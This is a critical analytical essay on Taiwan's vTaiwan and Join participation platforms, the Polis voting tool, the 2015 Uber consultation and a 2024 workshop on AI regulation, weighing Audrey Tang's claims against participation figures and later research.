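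The 200,000 figure is even less certain. MIT Technology Review described it in 2018 as the number of people who had taken part in a vTaiwan discussion. People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, a profile based on interviews with current volunteers, gives it as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020. The mailing list is more plausible, because 200,000 participants over 26 cases would average about 7,700 per case, whereas the Uber consultation had 1,737 voters and the one on alcohol about 450. At Barry's average of 1,000 people per issue, the total would be nearer 26,000, counting anyone who joined several consultations more than once.

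Smart Taiwan's *How Civic Technology Can Help Stop a Pandemic* gives the most inflated figure for participation in vTaiwan, almost half the population. The figure seems to come from confusing vTaiwan with Join, the government's own participation platform. Tang told Noveck that Join had had more than 10 million visitors in a country of 23 million, but those visitors did not necessarily take part in anything.

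### Why the government stopped using it

Hsu called vTaiwan "a tiger without teeth" in 2018, while he was in parliament. After he left, he told the Daily Beast that the platform "hasn't been used for any major decisions since 2018" and that legislators "don't take it seriously", because nothing obliges the government to adopt its recommendations. Noveck quotes both remarks in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* and adds that they confirm a long-held fear. This carries some weight because Noveck had done a good deal to make vTaiwan famous abroad.

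Hsu belonged to the opposition and had reasons to criticise the government, but the record mostly supports him. vTaiwan's case count was 26 in August 2018 and still 26 in January 2020. Karen Yu, from the governing party, told MIT Technology Review that vTaiwan was "not a huge priority" for the administration and had at times nearly ended. The best counterexample is a plan for a more open parliament. Tang said it went through the vTaiwan process and won the support of all four major parties, but acknowledged in 2021 that it mostly concerned parliament's internal procedures and might not lead to any new laws.

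Hsu attributes the decline to the lack of a legal duty, and Tang tried to create one. A clause in a digital communications bill would have obliged the cabinet to respond to citizen-led forums on issues that cut across ministries, but it did not pass. Tang called the reason technical, saying that Tsai's promise to create a digital ministry had made a clause giving the job to the whole cabinet out of date, and that the law founding the ministry could cover this instead. The ministry opened in 2022, but in September of that year Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Join platform & vTaiwan* still listed the government's freedom to refuse an issue among vTaiwan's weaknesses.

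Without a law, the process depended on a minister willing to summon officials from other ministries. Tang called this the "binding power", which Jaclyn Tsai held first and Tang later. Nobody held it between May and October 2016, and Tang says vTaiwan survived because members of parliament pressed the premier to continue it. Tang expected the opposition to keep applying this pressure, since open government benefits whoever is out of power. But a friendly minister was evidently not enough, since Tang was in the cabinet for the whole period in which the number of cases did not grow.

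The restriction to digital subjects also kept vTaiwan small. Chia-Liang Kao, the g0v co-founder, argued that the government should have used vTaiwan for the disputes over pensions and labour law, which mattered to far more people. MIT Technology Review presents the restriction as the Tsai government's choice, but it came partly from the volunteers, who in 2015 had limited vTaiwan to issues whose main stakeholders used the internet. In 2021 Tang said that anyone could start a vTaiwan discussion about anything, but that civil servants knew better how to find the people affected by non-digital issues, and so took those issues to Join.

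Volunteer fatigue is harder to document. By 2020 none of the people who sketched the original process still attended regularly, and Tang said the organisers were in about their fourth generation. Tang saw this turnover as a strength, because newcomers were free to redesign everything. But vTaiwan may also have lost the people who knew how to take a topic through the ministries. By 2025 People Powered found that five to seven active volunteers were running the project and were short of people and money.

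### What Join kept

Tang interprets this history differently. In an exchange on archive.tw, Tang calls vTaiwan "a prototype", parts of which the government built into Join and into a network of participation officers, civil servants in each ministry who handle public involvement. On this view, the government stopped needing vTaiwan because it had absorbed the method.

Join has the formal government backing that vTaiwan lacked. The responsible agency replies point by point to any petition with 5,000 signatures, and a national regulation makes public participation part of every ministry's work. By June 2022 people had filed 13,853 proposals, of which 289, about 2 per cent, had reached the threshold. Join's users are older and less technical than vTaiwan's, and the subjects have included plastic straws, a hospital in the far south and artificial insemination for single women.

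The petition system involves little deliberation, however. Bertelsmann Stiftung praises the quality of official replies but finds hardly any in-depth interaction among the people who sign. Supporters and opponents can post arguments in separate columns, a format Tang's team took from the Icelandic site Better Reykjavik. This format doesn't require anyone to look for a proposal that both sides could accept.

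Join's collaboration meetings follow a process modelled on vTaiwan's. The participation officers vote each month for two topics to take through it, with career civil servants as the main facilitators. They had handled 60 cases by January 2020, more than twice vTaiwan's total. Some of these processes also use Polis. MIT Technology Review describes a proposal to cane drunk drivers and people who commit sexual assault or child abuse, on which more than 10,000 people voted. At first they divided into supporters, opponents and a third camp that considered caning too mild. The statements that eventually won broad agreement were about prevention, such as fitting cars with alcohol locks.

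Tang is right that the deliberative part survived, but only as an option for officials. The rules recommend it when an issue is complex, the people affected disagree and the public is keen to take part. Tang confirmed in 2021 that neither Polis nor the vTaiwan process is mandatory. If the officers kept to two cases a month, they would have handled about 120 by June 2022. That is fewer than half the number of petitions that had reached the threshold of 5,000 signatures, and not every case began as a petition. A citizen who collects enough signatures can force the government to answer but not to hold a meeting. Volunteers ran the discussions at vTaiwan and could publish a result that embarrassed a ministry, whereas the ministries' own staff run them on Join.

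### The volunteers and the AI workshop of December 2024

vTaiwan itself became a volunteer project without direct government support. Its contact with officials continued for a time on an informal basis. In moda's *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*, a transcript from the digital ministry that apparently dates from late 2023, Tang remarks that ministry staff are active in g0v's chat channels during working hours because that is their job. Turan, a software developer, reports that vTaiwan's members want to work on things the ministry would use. Cui, who coordinates vTaiwan, says the group plans to consult the public on a basic law for artificial intelligence once the government publishes a draft.

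The consultation, held jointly with the Taiwan Network Information Center in December 2024, was about what Taiwan should consider when regulating AI. Yang and Bachmann, who helped to design the method and then evaluated it, describe two stages. By 17 December, 104 people had voted on Polis, which divided them into five opinion groups, the most it can report. The organisers picked out the five statements that divided voters most and used ChatGPT to summarise the groups. By contrast, the agenda for the Uber meeting had consisted of statements with more than 80 per cent support.

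On 20 December, 44 people came to a workshop in Taipei. They had chosen to attend, and some had not voted online. They rated each statement on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), heard people with different views explain their reasons, and voted again. They could see the results in real time.

The largest reported shift was on whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes, where the average rose from −0.17 to 0.69. The average on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data fell from −0.03 to −0.34, and more than half of those who voted on this question changed their answer (the published 53.1 per cent fits 17 people out of 32). Opinions about leaving AI's effects on industry to the market moved less, and 30 per cent of voters changed their answer.

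Yang and Bachmann conclude that deliberation reduced polarisation and built consensus. Their figures support this better for disclosure than for stereotypes. On disclosure, the spread of answers, measured by the standard deviation, shrank by a quarter as the group moved towards opposing the idea. On stereotypes, the average moved towards agreement by just over a fifth of the scale, but the standard deviation fell only from about 1.4 to 1.3, according to the formula that accompanies the results.

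No comparison group voted twice without a discussion, so it is unclear how much of the change came from hearing other people's reasons. Yang and Bachmann acknowledge that the live display may have drawn people towards the prevailing opinion, and recommend some secret voting. Participants also complained about the wording of the statements, so some may have changed their vote because they came to understand the question differently. With a few dozen volunteers and no demographic data, the result is weak evidence of Taiwanese opinion on AI, but it does suggest that people who attend such a meeting are willing to change their minds in public.

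The workshop had at most an indirect effect on Taiwan's AI Basic Act. vTaiwan presented the workshop's findings in March 2025 at a consultation held by the National Human Rights Commission. Cui told People Powered that some of them appeared in the commission's recommendations on the draft act, which was then before parliament. He did not name any provision that changed as a result, and he said vTaiwan had no figures on how many policies its work had directly shaped.

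Another meeting that December dealt with a new law against fraud, which the volunteers thought gave too little weight to human rights. vTaiwan filed a petition on Join to get an official response. The petition passed the threshold, and the organisers expected a follow-up meeting in October 2025.

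## Tang's explanation of why it worked, tested against the evidence

Tang attributes vTaiwan's success partly to Polis's lack of a reply button, which leaves people who dislike a statement no way to attack its author. Tang's 2016 post on the Uber consultation, which Nishio excerpts in translation, adds that Polis listed the statements with the highest approval first. This gave people who wanted their views noticed a reason to word them in a way the other side could accept.

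The map is meant to make opponents seem less alien. In a conversation on SayIt, a public archive of transcripts, Tang says that participants could see where their friends and family stood on Uber and reflect on each other's feelings. Participants also addressed feelings before solutions, both online and at the stakeholder meeting. In 2017 Tang told the Taipei Times that people who have carefully considered an opponent's position gain "some kind of inoculation" against rumours.

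Tang's explanation rests on the claim that most people agree on most things most of the time and that social media hides this. In another SayIt transcript, Tang says people would put far more effort into their disagreements if the same discussion took place on Facebook. Polis reverses this by giving stakeholders an agenda made up only of statements that win over the other side.

The 2016 post gives two signs that people moved towards each other. Four opinion groups merged into two early on, and the pro-Uber group grew by two percentage points after a member praised UberX for letting drivers work without joining a taxi fleet. Tang has said that some taxi drivers changed groups just by reading this statement. But the early map covered too few people for the merger to mean much, and two per cent of the people on the final map is only about 25. New voters also kept arriving, and Polis redrew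 the groups as they did, so the pro-Uber share could have risen even if no drivers changed sides.

Even a real shift would be hard to interpret. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* concedes that observers have reasonably asked whether Polis surveys a population or develops a consensus, especially since participants can see results while voting. Participants may have shifted because they found the other side's reasons persuasive or because they followed the majority.

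### Coherent blended volition

In the title of the post, Tang says that Uber was responding to vTaiwan's "coherent blended volition". The phrase comes from a debate about what goals to give a highly capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, and acts on the wishes they would share. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) suggested a variant called coherent aggregated volition.

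Goertzel came to think readers would confuse aggregating with averaging, according to GreaterWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) therefore used the term "blending," from creativity research. A blend combines parts of different views into something new instead of finding the midpoint between them. LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition* adds that everyone whose opinion goes into the blend must approve the result.

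Tang had joined discussions of the idea on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. In a July 2026 conversation on SayIt (2026), Tang says that digital twins of people deliberate on their behalf in Yudkowsky's version, while every step goes back to the community in the blended version. Tang calls extrapolation "an interesting ideal" but prefers blending, which is slower because people have to adjust at each step.

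Polis does only part of what the phrase describes. It ranks statements that individuals wrote and nobody can edit, so any blending has to happen when someone writes a new statement or when the stakeholders bargain. The multi-purpose taxi is a fair example of a blend, since it combines Uber's app and flexible fares with the legal status of a taxi. But it does not meet the condition that everyone approve, because Uber kept running UberX for months after the government wrote the new rules.

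### How the story changed

Tang's later accounts are tidier than the earlier ones. In an undated transcript on SayIt, Tang says ideas needed "more than 85% cross-group approval" before ministers considered them. The facilitators actually required the support of 80 per cent of all voters, a weaker test that a statement could pass with only about 55 per cent of the anti-Uber group. If the groups voted in proportion to their size, only two of the five popular statements in the Uber analysis, those on taxi quality and on vetting drivers, are certain to have had over 85 per cent support in both groups.

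At different times, Tang has described the consensus as three requirements, six demands and "10 broad agreements". These may be summaries of the same list at different levels of detail.

Tang's accounts differ more on what people agreed to. In the transcript with the 85 per cent rule, Tang says the package required all Uber cars to join taxi fleets, allowed surge pricing, banned fares below the taxi meter, set insurance rules and provided for rural areas, and that "nobody disagreed with those things". In an earlier account, given when the details were still a couple of months away, Tang lists the points the government had ratified. The first is that private cars dispatched through a digital platform should be legal, which is closer to what Uber wanted than a requirement to join a taxi fleet. Tang also says in that account that the group supported co-operatives for underserved areas but had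 "no clear consensus" on whether to subsidise their software or offer tax incentives.

Taxi drivers surrounded the legislature in July 2016, although perhaps nobody objected to the final wording of the package. Tang once acknowledged that UberX "did not yet meet these promises". Tang has also said, without giving numbers, that local co-operatives gained more from the new law than Uber did.

### What other Polis conversations look like

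*It Takes Three to Converse* (Lodewijk Gelauff, 2026) compares Polis conversations on a larger scale than anyone had before. Gelauff searched the web for published voting data, found 271 usable conversations, and analysed the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear start and finish. These contain 43,542 statements and about 6.5 million votes. The 119 conversations are not a random sample, since one Slovak organisation ran 22 of them.

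Among statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author, 81.7 per cent drew more agreement than disagreement. So Tang is right that people on Polis agree with most of what they read. But this makes the agreement over Uber less remarkable, because agreement is the usual result on Polis whatever the subject. A statement counts towards the figure even if it wins by only 51 votes to 49. Because Gelauff counts all voters together, a statement can also count when one group rejects it outright, so the figure does not measure how common bridging statements are.

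A majority agreed with 84 per cent of the statements that participants wrote, but with only 70 per cent of those that organisers entered before voting began. The difference fits Tang's idea that participants word their views to win support. It could also arise because organisers deliberately start with divisive positions, and Gelauff cannot tell which explanation is right.

The software also contributes to agreement, because since 2018 Polis has favoured popular statements when selecting what to show next. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported gets 121 times the weight of an equally distinctive one that everyone rejected. This cannot explain the Uber results, since every statement had an equal chance of being shown in 2015. Gelauff points out that a bug switched off the preference for popular statements between March 2025 and July 2026, so comparing conversations from that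 period with others could show how much agreement this preference creates.

Polis reported two groups in 74.6 per cent of the conversations. Two is also the minimum, so the merging of four groups into two over Uber looks more like the software's normal behaviour than a reconciliation. The groups also depend partly on the order in which votes arrived, because Polis starts each calculation from its previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, their number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, rising in 33 of them. Gelauff does not regard either result as more correct.

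This matters for bridging because a statement can only bridge the groups that Polis has drawn. Gelauff did not recalculate which statements would still qualify, but the worst-case arithmetic behind the minimum figures for the Uber statements extends to a group of any size:

minimum agreement in a group = 1 − (1 − overall agreement) / group's share of voters

If a group contains a fifth of the voters, a statement with 95 per cent support overall must have at least 75 per cent support in that group, whereas one with 82 per cent overall could have as little as 10 per cent. The Uber statement on taxi quality would therefore keep broad support in each group under almost any division of the participants, while the one on paid carpooling might not.

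Gelauff's data on individual participants are harder to reconcile with Tang's account of opponents who learn from each other over several weeks. The median first visit lasted about four minutes and produced 28 votes. Only 8.5 per cent of participants are known to have come back after a break of an hour or more, and about 16 per cent wrote a statement. Polis recognises returning visitors poorly, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, few people can have seen the map, reconsidered and returned with a milder proposal. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) calls the process "minimally reflective" because participants engage with other people's views only by voting on them. If statements about Uber did become more moderate, a small number of persistent writers and the moderators were probably responsible.

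### Vague statements and missing disputes

Bridging statements might also succeed because each side reads them differently, as Uber and the transport ministry did with fair rules. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, using four Polis conversations, one from the Uber consultation and three from Austria's citizens' assembly on climate policy.

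They measure ambiguity by how much people disagree when they apply a statement to concrete cases. For the Uber data, a language model played 30 people with different interests, who each judged whether a statement would permit or prohibit 60 invented cases. If x is the average judgment on a case, from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (permitted), then

disagreement = 4x(1 − x)

An even split gives 1, a nine-to-one split gives 0.36, and unanimity gives 0. The statement's ambiguity is the average over all the cases. Dong and colleagues compared this ambiguity with the statement's agreement rate in whichever opinion group liked the statement less.

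Vaguer statements were not reliably better at bridging in any of the four conversations. In the Uber data, the correlation between ambiguity and bridging stayed close to zero, and in the Austrian conversation on energy, the more ambiguous statements did somewhat worse. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in British group discussions where an AI had drafted the statements. More ambiguous drafts received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and won over hardly any opponents.

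This is useful evidence against the objection, but it is not decisive. The main Uber analysis covers only 63 statements, so a true correlation of up to about 0.25 could look like zero. Dong and colleagues removed 22 statements that compared Uber with taxis, some of them probably among the most divisive. They also scored machine translations from Chinese, and they checked the simulated judges against real people only on American university speech policies, where the correlation was a moderate 0.48. The measure also counts silence as ambiguity, so a precise demand for passenger insurance would score as ambiguous in a case about driving licences. Vagueness probably doesn't explain why statements bridge in general, though it may still explain the popularity of a few, such as the one on fair rules.

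A precise statement can also mislead if the agenda leaves out everything that people disagree about. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) describes a related problem with lists of the most popular statements. If 51 per cent of participants support one set of statements and 49 per cent support another, only the first set appears. Group-aware consensus removes the majority's advantage by giving both sets a low score, but the list then omits both sides' main concerns.

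Researchers in social choice, the mathematical study of collective decisions, propose choosing a list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. Their basic requirement, called justified representation, ensures that a large minority with a common view gets some representation, even if the rest of the public rejects that view. If 1,000 people vote and the list has room for ten statements, any 100 people who all agree with some statement must include at least one person who agrees with something on the list.

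In *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, Venkat (2024) compared a summary of this type with the Polis summary and with a third designed to avoid contradictory statements. In a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample, participants consistently felt that the social-choice summary represented their concerns better than the Polis summary did. The trial did not test whether stakeholders would find it easier to reach a deal, which was the purpose of Tang's agenda. A list that includes the disputes might well make that harder.

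### Other explanations

Nobody ran the same consultation with and without Polis, so its contribution remains unknown. The nearest comparison is between two of vTaiwan's own cases. The proposal on closely held companies became law after a discussion on an ordinary forum, while parliament never passed the bill on online alcohol sales, which very probably did go through Polis. These cases suggest that Polis was neither necessary nor sufficient for a proposal to become law, but their subjects differ too much to show whether it helps.

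Politics explains part of the early success. In a March 2016 seminar recorded on SayIt, Tang said that representative democracy in Taiwan was only about 20 years old, so the government had no long tradition to defend and was "much more willing to listen" to new methods. The occupation of parliament had made listening more urgent. These political conditions explain the ministries' cooperation better than a voting tool does. They may also help explain why vTaiwan lost influence after 2016, since the new government had just won an election and had less need to prove that it listened, though Tang maintains that the government had absorbed the method.

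Much of the persuasion took place away from Polis. Tang describes asking people connected to the taxi fleets to settle with the economics ministry what they wanted from Uber, and adds that "the outside doesn't have to see it". Tang says that at the stakeholder meeting the organisers asked each party in turn whether it would compromise and recorded the answers on a whiteboard like a progress bar. The transport ministry agreed in this way to the taxi fleet's offer of a new class of taxi in return for surge pricing.

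Polis participants vote on each statement separately, so they cannot make this kind of offer, in which their support depends on what someone else concedes. Polis may have shown the parties which demands participants supported, but the exchange of surge pricing for new taxis needed people who could speak for their organisations and facilitators who kept them talking.

The government had the power to punish Uber throughout. By mid-August 2015, when the voting ended, it had fined the company about US$1 million, according to a photo caption in Toh's *Taiwan Says It May Order Uber to Exit the Market* (2016). FPRI's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017) reports that in February 2016 a higher court overturned the ruling that had stopped the transport ministry from banning Uber. Six months later the government was considering ordering the company out of the country. This pressure, which ended in the heavy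 fines of 2017, is a simpler explanation for Uber's compliance than the social norms Tang credits.

### From Uber back to AI

In 2023 Taiwan's digital ministry, led by Tang, began holding alignment assemblies, in which members of the public discuss how AI should behave and what rules it needs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also sought public input, using Polis with about 1,000 American adults to draft principles for a language model, as Gelauff notes.

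In March 2024, 447 Taiwanese citizens deliberated on how to protect the integrity of information online. They talked in small groups where they could reply to each other directly, which Polis doesn't allow. If Tang's account of the reply button were the whole explanation, these discussions should have been hostile, as the forums were. But a small group with a set procedure differs from an open forum in many other ways, which may matter more than whether people can reply.

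Tang now wants AI to do some of the bridging. In the July 2026 conversation on SayIt, Tang speaks of training limited systems that are good at bridging communities "without trying to optimize an abstract metric", though Polis ranks its statements by such a metric. Later that month, in SayIt's *2026-07-29 NHK Interview* (2026), Tang recommended giving a long abusive message to a language model and asking it for the differences and the "uncommon ground", so that the reader can answer the one constructive sentence and ignore the rest. A reader who sees only the sentence the model picked out can't check it the way anyone can check a bridging statement on Polis against the published votes.
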